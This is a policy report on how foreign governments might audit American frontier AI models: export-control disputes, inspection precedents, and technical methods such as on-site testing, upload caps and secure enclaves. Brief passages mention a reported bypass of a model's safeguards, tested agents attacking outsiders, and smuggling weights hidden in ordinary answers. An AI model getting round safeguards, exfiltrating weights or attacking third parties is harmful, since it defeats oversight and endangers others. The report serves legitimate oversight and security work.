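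One possible reply from the government is that a user can copy a model's abilities by distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this probably would not persuade a court. People can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, but the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export.

The other reply is that some of a model's answers are controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include software for cyberattacks. This argument applies more strongly to auditors than to ordinary customers, because auditors may switch off a model's safeguards and ask it for attack code. But since 2022 the rules have let companies send many hacking tools to users in friendly countries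 without a licence, so a British auditor might not need one.

Working in the lab's San Francisco office makes little legal difference if a foreign tester sees only the model's answers. White-box access matters more, because letting the tester inspect the weights probably counts as a release of technology. The lab would then have to check each tester's citizenship and whether the Bureau of Industry and Security controls the material for that country.

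**Weights sent abroad.** This is the clearest case, since the weights are the technology itself and they leave the country.

### What happened to the control on model weights?

In January 2025 the departing Biden administration added the weights of the most powerful closed models to the list of controlled items through the AI Diffusion Rule, which otherwise dealt mostly with chips. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* gives the entry's number as 4E091.

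Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explained in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Many accounts, including Rozenshtein's and the Harvard Law Review's, nevertheless describe it as rescinded in May 2025. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule, because the government has five years to pursue violations.

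The government formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 as part of a new regulation on advanced chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The regulation took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). The rescission appears to have also removed the rule's control on model weights.

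The new regulation covers remote access to chips, not to models. A company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The regulation does not affect a European official who queries an American model.

The regulation does show that BIS now claims more authority over remote services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was outside its rules. The legal basis is probably stronger than it would be for a control on using a model, because BIS is attaching conditions to exported physical chips.

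### The June 2026 directive

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked agencies to design a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that nothing in the section on this system authorises mandatory licensing. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence.

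| Date (June 2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign access, and Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected partners use Mythos 5 |
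| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models |

The dispute began when Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the treasury secretary about it, and the directive followed within about a day. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release (The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

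Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required a licence before Anthropic gave either model to any foreign person, "wherever located". In his letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, he also threatened civil and criminal penalties. The ban covered foreign government testers and Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the flaw. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

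#### The legal basis

Lutnick cited two powers. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The second is a BIS rule that lets the bureau require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

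He used an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends privately to tell a company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor exports to China, but that they normally concern specific buyers. This one covered every foreigner. A risk of Chinese or Russian military use might justify strict checks on users, but it is a weak reason to block a British government laboratory.

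The directive probably did not contradict the executive order in law, although some critics also argue that it did. The order provides only that its section on frontier models does not authorise licensing, and a later section preserves agencies' existing powers. The critics have a better political case, because a company that read the order on 2 June had little reason to expect a licence requirement ten days later.

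#### What remained after the controls ended?

The letter of 26 June exempted selected partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. It applied only to Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Four days later, Commerce withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after reviewing the security concerns, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

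Fable 5 returned to the public. Anthropic still limited its Mythos models to approved users.

The withdrawal left the main legal question unanswered. Legion argues in its lawsuit that Commerce exceeded its authority, but the government can now say there is no directive for a court to strike down.

A future ban might be easier to carry out. Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the dispute to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). If the company can identify foreign users, it could block them and keep serving Americans, which would remove one reason for Washington to hesitate.

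The June letters also show how the government could permit an audit. Commerce could approve a named foreign institute and its staff, as it approved selected partners on 26 June. It could limit the approval to particular models and testing conditions, and withdraw it if the institute violated those limits.

### Was the directive justified?

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, argued that Anthropic had left the government little choice. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a credible partner had shown Fable 5 could work as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

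Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the more general defence that export controls have always covered software and know-how, and that if foreigners might obtain a dangerous capability, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical argument later. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and did not need to (S&P Global (2026)).

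Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings said Amazon's team had asked the kind of questions defenders would normally ask. The full technical evidence does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell how serious the flaw was.

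Other objections apply even if the flaw was serious. *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (Frazier, 2026) argues that people should be able to know the rules in advance and that the government should treat similar cases alike. Commerce published no standard and imposed no similar control on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although Anthropic said that model could find the same vulnerabilities. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of its models, which made the decision look personal to some observers.

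Members of Congress from both parties asked whether other companies should expect the same treatment as Anthropic (Duncan, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*, 2026). The European Commission said that the U.S. export controls on Anthropic should not be discriminatory (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026).

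The argument for acting quickly is reasonable, since a government may need to suspend access for a few days while engineers check a dangerous flaw. But the need for speed doesn't explain why the ban had to cover every foreign user, or why it lasted 18 days. Rasser proposes a specialised agency with emergency powers set by law. The agency could in time recognise allies' reviews.

### The unpublished review framework

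Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber abilities. Developers can then give the government up to 30 days of early access and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that receive the model next.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) from the Center for American Progress. The left-leaning think tank argues that the system is voluntary in name only. On 26 June, two weeks after the Anthropic directive, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a wider launch in July.

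De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some review before release is reasonable but complains that developers do not know when the 30 days begin, what happens when they end or how to appeal. About 100 organisations had early access by August, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. She suggests that the government could publish the thresholds for review while keeping its tests classified, as it does when controlling encryption and computer hardware.

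**Does the framework bar sharing with foreign governments?** The executive order does not mention foreign governments. A foreign testing institute could be one of the "trusted partners", but it would then have to wait for the American review and might need American approval. In September the White House asked for new models to be withheld from Britain, a request it reportedly reversed in October. That looks more like a rule that Americans go first than a permanent ban. But on 13 October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed sharing with foreign governments among the questions that the unpublished framework left open.

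Congress could replace this arrangement with law. A draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require independent audits and security testing of frontier systems. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, matters more for foreign testers. It would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, so they could need a licence to test a model remotely if BIS put it on its control list. Bills that the outgoing Congress does not pass will lapse in early January 2027, and supporters would have to reintroduce them.

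### Classification and trade secrets

Under an executive order from 2009, U.S. officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. They normally cannot classify a model that a company built for its own business, but they can classify the results of the government's own tests. A foreign institute could therefore test a model that the National Security Agency had already examined and never learn what the agency found. The government can share classified results with allies that have agreed to protect them.

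Nuclear weapons are unusual in that, under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design can be secret from the moment somebody creates it, even in a private laboratory. Congress could pass a similar law for AI but has not.

Trade-secret law gives Washington less control over audits, because the owner of a secret may choose to share it. A lab can legally show an auditor its training methods under a confidentiality agreement. If the auditor secretly copies files for a foreign government, U.S. prosecutors could bring charges under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which allows up to 15 years in prison. The threat of prosecution might make a lab more willing to admit auditors, though it offers little protection once an auditor has left the United States.

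### Can a trade agreement protect source code?

Article 19.16 of the U.S.–Mexico–Canada agreement bars governments from demanding source code, or algorithms expressed in that code, as a condition of sale. But a regulator or court can order a company to preserve the code and make it available for a specific investigation or inspection.

If an American lab's agent broke into a hospital's computers in Toronto, the agreement would allow a Canadian regulator with the necessary powers under Canadian law to require the lab to provide the relevant code for its investigation. Canada could not, however, require every lab to hand over its code before selling a model there.

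Routine audits are harder to classify. A regulator might call its examination of each new model a specific inspection, while the lab might argue that it is really a condition of sale. Canada would have a stronger case if it asked for particular files to answer a stated safety question.

The article does not restrict black-box testing, which requires no source code. It also may not protect weights from a government that wants to inspect them, since no programmer writes them.

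The United States has a similar agreement with Japan but none with the EU, Britain or Australia, so source-code clauses do not limit the Commission's powers under the AI Act. In 2023 American negotiators stopped supporting such a clause in World Trade Organization talks, partly to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies.

### Tariffs and other retaliation

The United States can also make foreign oversight expensive for the country that conducts it. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows the U.S. trade representative to investigate foreign rules that unfairly burden American commerce. The trade representative must consult the other government and can then impose tariffs on that country's goods or restrict its companies' services in the United States.

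France's tax on digital services is a useful precedent. In 2019 the U.S. trade representative investigated the tax and found that it discriminated against American companies, partly because its revenue thresholds mostly caught large American firms. The United States announced 25% tariffs on $1.3 billion of French goods but suspended them before collecting any. In 2021 the two governments reached a compromise within a wider agreement on international taxation. American officials could make the same complaint about frontier AI rules, which also apply mainly to large American companies, even when worded neutrally.

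The Trump administration now makes these threats over regulation as well as taxes. In February 2025 the president ordered officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign fines and digital rules. That December the trade representative named European companies that might face restrictions, including the AI developer Mistral. Trump threatened tariffs again after the EU fined Google in July 2026. Section 301 has become more important since February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law Trump had used to impose many of his earlier tariffs did not authorise them.

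There is no public sign that Washington has imposed a tariff because a foreign government tested an American model. The threat of a tariff is probably greatest when a regulator is considering a large fine or a ban, since those cost American companies far more than a request for documents. A tariff would not remove the Commission's legal right to examine a model, but member states whose exporters would pay for it might press the Commission not to use that right. The EU could retaliate under its 2023 anti-coercion law, which lets it restrict trade in goods and services with a country that uses economic pressure to change European policy.

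## How have other sensitive industries let foreign inspectors in?

The United States has let foreign inspectors into civil nuclear sites and private chemical plants, and up to the gates of a rocket-motor factory. It has sent inspectors to check the audits of Chinese companies. In Britain, specialists have spent years reading the source code for telephone-network equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese company. In each case, the parties had to settle what the inspectors could see, who would watch them and what the host could refuse.

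### Nuclear sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects American nuclear sites because the United States invited it to. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, meant to detect anyone diverting uranium or plutonium from civil uses to bombs. The treaty places no such duty on the United States, which already had the bomb. West Germany, Japan and other allies complained that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and expose their secrets while American competitors faced no inspections. The United States therefore offered its own civil sites for inspection, under an agreement that took effect in 1980.

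The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Additional Protocol Bulletin* (2008) explains that the United States must accept safeguards at all civil nuclear facilities except those of "direct national security significance", and that the U.S. government decides which facilities are eligible. The IAEA then chooses facilities from the government's list, according to slides published by the National Academies. The agency can verify a plant's design, take samples and compare the plant's records with the material it finds there.

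An Additional Protocol, in force since 2009, opened more kinds of nuclear-related sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The U.S. government may still refuse any access that would reveal activities of direct national security significance, or information associated with them, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Additional Protocol to the U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*.

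The government can also choose managed access, in which inspectors work under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the question they are checking. A site may hide or exclude sensitive equipment, processes and commercial information, but it must make a reasonable effort to give inspectors the data they need in some other way. An NRC employee normally accompanies the inspectors.

In its annual statements, the IAEA has routinely concluded that the nuclear material it checked in countries like the United States stayed in peaceful use. This conclusion does not cover American weapons, which the agency never inspects. The inspections are valuable mainly because other countries can see the United States accepting some of the burden it asks of them.

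### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sends international inspectors into private factories, because a plant that makes ingredients for pesticides may also be able to make ingredients for nerve gas. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, in The Hague. The U.S. Congress set its conditions for their visits in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, parts of which read like a list of everything an American company might fear from a foreign inspector:

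- A plant's owner may refuse entry "for any reason or no reason". The U.S. government must then get a warrant from a judge. Anyone who still obstructs the inspection faces a fine of up to $25,000 a day and possibly prison.
- An FBI agent accompanies every team. Officials from the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies may not come, so a company need not worry that they will use the visit to look for other violations.
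- No sample may leave the United States for analysis, and the owner decides who takes it.
- Inspectors may not look at financial, pricing, personnel, research or patent data unless the convention requires it.
- For the less sensitive types of plant, a judge may not issue a warrant that would take the national total above 20 routine inspections a year.
- If an inspector leaks a trade secret, the company can sue the U.S. government for compensation. Once the company has presented a plausible case, the government has to disprove it.

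The president can also reject individual inspectors, and no court may review the decision.

Besides routine visits, the convention allows "challenge inspections", which a member can request at any site it suspects in another member's territory. The host may then use managed access, which lets it cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the convention's lists. This limit lets inspectors find out whether a plant handles a banned chemical without learning the recipe for a legal one.

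The convention does not let a country refuse a challenge inspection altogether, but the 1998 Act lets the president deny any inspection that may threaten national security. Using that power could put the United States in breach of the convention. No country had requested a challenge inspection by the convention's 25th anniversary in 2022, so the conflict had remained theoretical.

The convention keeps inspection reports confidential, so it is difficult to say what the routine inspections of American plants have found. But the Act requires the president to tell Congress each year about suspected industrial espionage by inspectors and any trade secrets that companies claim to have lost.

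### Soviet inspectors in Utah

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each country could keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's factories around the clock, according to the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The Soviet Union chose a plant in Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made motors for the banned Pershing II missile. The plant became the only American defence factory ever to have Soviet inspectors continuously on site, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official history of the treaty.

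Hercules was still making other rocket motors at Magna, and 400 to 500 vehicles passed through each week. Before the inspectors arrived, the Americans enclosed the plant with a nine-foot fence about two miles long and built one exit road for any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile or its longest stage. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American escorts accompanied the inspectors everywhere "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more", as the general in charge put it.

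The inspectors watched the exits, patrolled the fence and checked large cargo with a tape measure and a measuring rod. They looked for anything longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres, the size of the Pershing II's first stage, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The two governments later reduced the length threshold to 3.25 metres. The inspectors could therefore check what left the plant without watching Hercules make it.

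American inspectors had a harder job at Votkinsk, in Russia. The factory had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and could still legally make the SS-25, so measuring the outside of a missile was not enough to identify it. The Americans installed an X-ray machine called CargoScan to measure the second stage while the missile was inside its railcar.

In March 1990, Soviet officials did not yet accept that CargoScan, the scanning machine, was ready, and they sent three missiles out of the factory without letting the Americans scan them. The Americans took photographs and had one missile's container opened, and Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries then spent five days at the plant and agreed on new operating procedures. CargoScan was working by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

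The treaty gave neither country a general right to refuse these inspections on security grounds. Disputes went to a joint commission in Geneva, and each government knew the other could retaliate at the other plant. The monitoring continued until May 2001, almost ten years after the Soviet Union dissolved. Neither side appears to have publicly reported finding a banned missile at the gates.

### Chinese audit papers

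The American case for examining Chinese audits resembles the European case for examining American models, since both governments claim the right to set conditions for foreign companies that use their markets. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to oversee the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The board inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, but China obstructed its inspections for over a decade, arguing that audit papers might contain state secrets.

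In 2020, Congress threatened to ban trading in the shares of companies whose auditors the U.S. audit regulator, the PCAOB, could not fully inspect for three years in a row. The SEC, the U.S. stock-market regulator, estimated in *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations* that roughly 200 Chinese companies were at risk, with a combined market value of $1 trillion to $2 trillion. China signed an agreement on audit inspections in August 2022.

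Under the agreement, the PCAOB alone chooses which firms and audits to examine, sees complete papers and interviews the staff involved, according to its *Fact Sheet* (2022). Inspectors use a "view only" process for a limited set of restricted data, including personal information.

China emphasised other terms. Jones Day's *US and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials* (2022) describes China's account, in which the Americans would receive the papers through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in interviews. Both accounts could be accurate. The governments had not published the agreement, as the law firm Davis Polk noted, so outsiders had to rely on competing summaries.

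The board sent 32 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks, where they inspected eight audits by KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm (Winston & Strawn, *PCAOB Resets the Clock on Delisting for China-Based Companies*). They found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight, according to The Accountant. The board's chair said such high rates were not unexpected in a first inspection. Eight audits are too few to show how common bad audits are in China, but the inspections did show that the board could find faults and publish them. In December 2022 the board declared that it had complete access for the first time.

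China can still refuse inspections, but its companies would risk losing their American listings. It can also withdraw its most sensitive companies from American exchanges. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange.

The arrangement still needs attention from senior officials. In October 2026, as Washington increased its scrutiny of the agreement, the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China and watched inspections in Shanghai, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026).

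### Huawei's source code

Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, England, in 2010 under an arrangement with the British government, which worried about the company's role in important telephone networks. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* describes how the centre worked.

Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the centre's permanent staff needed the level of British security clearance required for the intelligence services, and they did their core work on secure premises. The National Cyber Security Centre, a British government agency, approved the work programme. The agency's chief executive chaired the oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. Each year the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked whether Huawei's headquarters had interfered.

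The 2020 audit found only minor problems, including late deliveries of equipment the centre had requested from Huawei. It did not cover the quality of the technical work. The oversight board complained that a contractual matter had limited the government agency's freedom to choose which products the centre examined, and insisted that the agency alone should make this choice.

In 2019 the board reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering (Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei*, 2019), but did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. The following year's report described a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use (Converge Digest's *UK's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation*). Huawei fixed the individual flaws that the centre reported in 2020, but the board saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's products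 that year.

#### Was it the same code?

Reading Huawei's source code was useful only if its equipment in Britain ran the same code. A program translates source code into the file that a machine runs, called a binary. A dishonest supplier could show inspectors clean source code and install a binary made from different code. Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* describes this risk and notes that the oversight board could not properly verify that the binaries matched the source code.

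The centre can test for a match by compiling the source code and comparing the result with the installed binary. Small differences in the tools or settings can produce different files from the same code, so Huawei first had to make its software build the same way each time. In 2020, ten years after the centre opened, Huawei supplied eight product builds that met the British standard for matching. It promised to extend this to all officially released versions of the network products it sold in Britain from that December.

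American export controls on Huawei disrupted the arrangement even though the United States had no part in it. The restrictions reduced the centre's productivity, and in 2020 Huawei had to move the centre into a new company to keep it running. When Washington tightened the restrictions that May, British officials feared they could no longer get enough assurance about some new products. In July the British government decided to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks by the end of 2027. Washington could similarly disrupt a foreign audit of an American lab by withdrawing permission halfway through.

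### The inspections that Washington rejected

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would have required countries to declare relevant sites and accept visits to some of them. Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that by late July 2001, more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states had backed the chairman's draft as a basis for agreement. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the draft even with changes, and the talks collapsed.

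The text of his speech, in the U.S. State Department's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), gives three main reasons.

Inspectors would have had too many sites to cover. The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and they changed often. Factories that make the ingredients of chemical weapons are fairly few and recognisable, but almost any reasonably sized biological laboratory could do some weapons work. Mahley argued that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not give useful, accurate or complete information.

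**Commercial secrets.** A drug factory's capacity can reveal the size of its market, and the layout of its ordinary equipment can reveal why the factory is efficient. The draft allowed companies to hide these things, but inspectors might still infer them. A company that hid too much could also look guilty, which a competitor could exploit by making a false accusation.

**Biodefence.** The United States had the largest declared programme for defending against biological attack, and a full description of it would help an attacker.

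*The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) called the decision a "huge mistake". Two weeks earlier, James Leonard, a former American ambassador, had told Congress that the protocol was imperfect but would improve American security (included in Mahley, 2001, *The Biological Weapons Convention*).

Commercial secrecy probably wasn't decisive by itself. American chemical companies have secrets too, and Congress accepted inspections of their plants after adding safeguards. But the U.S. government expected almost no security benefit from biological inspections, so even a modest risk to secrets seemed too great. A lab or an American official could make the same argument against a foreign AI audit if the auditors asked for extensive access without explaining what it would reveal.

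The argument that there are too many organizations to inspect is weaker for frontier AI, because about 10 leading developers are easier to list than thousands of biological laboratories. It would be much stronger against a plan to inspect everyone who modifies a downloadable model.

### What made inspection tolerable?

| Case | What did each side give? | What did inspectors want to know? | How did the host protect secrets? | Could the host refuse? |
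|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear sites | The United States volunteered for checks that others must accept | Has civil material stayed in peaceful use? | Managed access and escorts | Yes, on national-security grounds |
| Chemical plants | All members accept inspection | Does the plant make only what it declared? | Samples stay in the country, and some data are off limits | Yes under U.S. law, perhaps in breach of the treaty |
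| Magna and Votkinsk | Each opened one plant to the other | Is a banned missile leaving? | Inspectors stay at the exits and fence | No general right |
| Chinese audits | China gave access to keep its companies' U.S. listings | Did the auditor do enough work? | View-only process for restricted data | In practice, at the cost of the listings |
| Huawei | Huawei gave access to keep selling in Britain | Is the software safe? | Vetted staff and secure premises | In practice, at the cost of sales |

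Reciprocity worked best at Magna and Votkinsk, where each country had something similar to offer. Most countries that want to examine American models have no frontier lab that Washington would want to examine in return, but they do have customers for those models. The audit and Huawei cases suggest that access to a large market can replace reciprocity, which favours the EU over a small country acting alone.

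Inspection is also much easier to accept when it addresses a narrow question. The Soviet inspectors needed two measurements, whereas Huawei's evaluators needed access to nearly all of a large body of software because they were looking for any weakness in it. Checking whether an AI model is safe is a similarly broad task. A foreign auditor would have a better chance of being accepted with a narrower question, such as whether a lab ran the tests described in its safety report.

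Congress wrote the American right to refuse a chemical inspection into a public law, and the government negotiated the nuclear exemption in advance, so allies knew about both before the first inspector arrived. But the June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models came in a private letter with almost no notice. A published right of refusal, limited to stated security reasons, would protect the United States and let foreign auditors plan for it.

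Escorting inspectors would also work fairly well for AI. An American official could sit with a foreign tester at a lab, much as an FBI agent accompanies a chemical inspector. Keeping the weights on American servers would be equivalent to keeping chemical samples in the country.

### Where does the comparison break down?

Nuclear inspectors can do a kind of accounting that has no equivalent for model weights. For each plant, they calculate:

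missing material = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30, it should have 110 kilograms left. If inspectors find only 102, the missing 8 kilograms are about the amount the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. Measurement errors complicate the calculation at large plants, but a real theft still leaves less material behind.

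Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector's count would not reveal the theft. An inspection could also create another opportunity for theft, because the inspector might copy the weights. Computer chips are easier to count, which is one reason proposals for a nuclear-style agency for AI often start with them.

Missiles and chemicals also have properties that stay the same after the inspector leaves, such as the length of a Pershing II motor. A lab can change a model within weeks and keep its name, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview between UK AISI's tests in April and May 2026. Even if the weights stay the same, the lab can change the model's instructions or switch off a filter.

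Huawei's centre is the closest precedent because its staff had to deal with products that anyone could copy and that the company kept updating. They also had to check that the code they read was the code in use, just as an AI auditor would have to check that the tested model was the deployed one.

Auditing an AI model would in some respects be harder than auditing source code. A specialist can often tell what source code does by reading it, but nobody can yet read a model's billions of weights and reliably predict how it will behave. Matching two sets of weights would prove that they were identical, but it wouldn't show that either was safe.

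The centre also shows how many people such work takes. It had 39 staff for one company's products and completed 30 reports in 2020, a year disrupted by the pandemic. The European AI Office may have at most about eight safety staff for each frontier developer.

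## How can a model be checked without handing over its weights or code?

An American lab can let a foreign inspector test a model without handing over a copy of it. The simplest way is for the inspector to work on the lab's premises, which needs no new technology but requires a lot of trust on both sides. Secure enclaves (protected areas on chips) and cryptographic proofs can replace some of that trust. Both have worked on real models, though nobody has publicly demonstrated either on one of the largest models.

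### Testing on the lab's premises

For an on-site test, the lab loads the model onto a machine in a locked room, and the testers run their questions and programs there. The machine has no internet connection, so agents cannot attack outsiders as they did during UK AISI's test in July 2026. (In a post of 1 October, UK AISI described security changes to its own test environment and the work that remained.) The precedents from nuclear sites, chemical plants and Huawei's evaluation centre suggest some rules for such a visit:

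- The lab and the foreign government agree on a list of named testers in advance, and an American official may escort them.
- Testers leave their phones and laptops outside and use the lab's machines.
- Their programs may read the weights if the safety question requires it, but the machine blocks copying.
- Notes and results leave the building only after the lab has checked them for trade secrets.

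The last rule is the most likely to cause disputes, because a lab could call an embarrassing result a trade secret. The agreement should therefore list what the lab may remove, such as details of training methods, and name someone outside the lab to settle disagreements. Testers should always be free to report their overall conclusion and to say that the lab removed something.

Working on the lab's machines also exposes the testers' questions to the lab. If the lab records them and they end up in the training data for its next model, that model may do well on the test only because it has seen the answers. This can happen by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. A lab can promise not to keep logs, but a visiting tester can't easily check.

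### How long would it take to smuggle out a model?

A lab can slow the theft of a model's weights by limiting how much data leaves its servers each day. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, copying it would take 100 days.

| What the thief copies | Daily limit | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters at one byte each | 10 gigabytes | 100 days |
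| The same model, compressed to half a byte each | 10 gigabytes | 50 days |
| One trillion parameters at one byte each | 100 megabytes | 27 years |
| One trillion parameters at one byte each | 4 megabytes (about a million tokens of text) | 685 years |

The researcher Roy Rinberg writes that Anthropic has adopted upload limits because weights are so large. The limit for visiting testers could be very low, since they need to take away only scores and notes. Even at 10 gigabytes a day, a tester could remove only 14% of the one-terabyte model during a two-week visit.

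The cap on outgoing data has to cover every route out of the building, which is harder to enforce across the lab's ordinary business than in one locked room. If a lab sends its customers a trillion tokens a day, about four terabytes of text leave its servers. A thief who controlled those servers could try to hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. A cap also does not protect training methods.

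### A sealed test inside a chip

A secure enclave can hide both the weights from the inspector and the questions from the lab. Suppose a foreign institute wants to test an American model with 500 secret questions about biological weapons. The steps below combine the procedures in Trask and colleagues and in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025).

1. The lab and the institute review the program that will run the test, and both approve it. They also agree on what it will release at the end, such as the number of dangerous answers. They can rehearse with an invented model and invented questions.
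2. One of them rents a machine with a secure enclave from a cloud company and starts it. Whoever does this can switch the machine off but gets no other privileges.
3. As each piece of software loads, the chip calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The chip then signs the hashes with a secret key that only it holds. This signed statement is a remote attestation.
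4. Each side compares the hashes with those of the approved software. It also checks that the statement includes a random number it has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation.
5. If everything matches, the lab sends its encrypted weights and the institute sends its encrypted questions. Each releases its decryption key to the enclave and to nobody else.
6. The enclave runs the test in encrypted memory and releases only the agreed result. It then shuts down and destroys its temporary keys.

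The cloud company owns the machine but should see only encrypted data. It would have to conspire with the chip's manufacturer to read the weights or fake the result.

Step 4 works only if both sides know which software produces the expected hash. The best way to establish this is to publish the source code and let anyone compile it into an identical file. Huawei's evaluators had the same problem when they tried to match source code to the software on British networks.

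Step 1 is difficult when the code is secret. The lab may not want to reveal how it runs its model efficiently, and the institute may not want to reveal how it scores answers. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code, while the enclave checks that those parts use only functions from an approved list. If no function on the list can send data out of the enclave, the hidden code can't leak the other side's secrets.

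Enclaves might also make it easier for a lab to accept the European Commission's power to have logging switched off during an evaluation. The lab could still monitor the network and the amount of data leaving the machine, but not read the questions.

### What have the trials shown?

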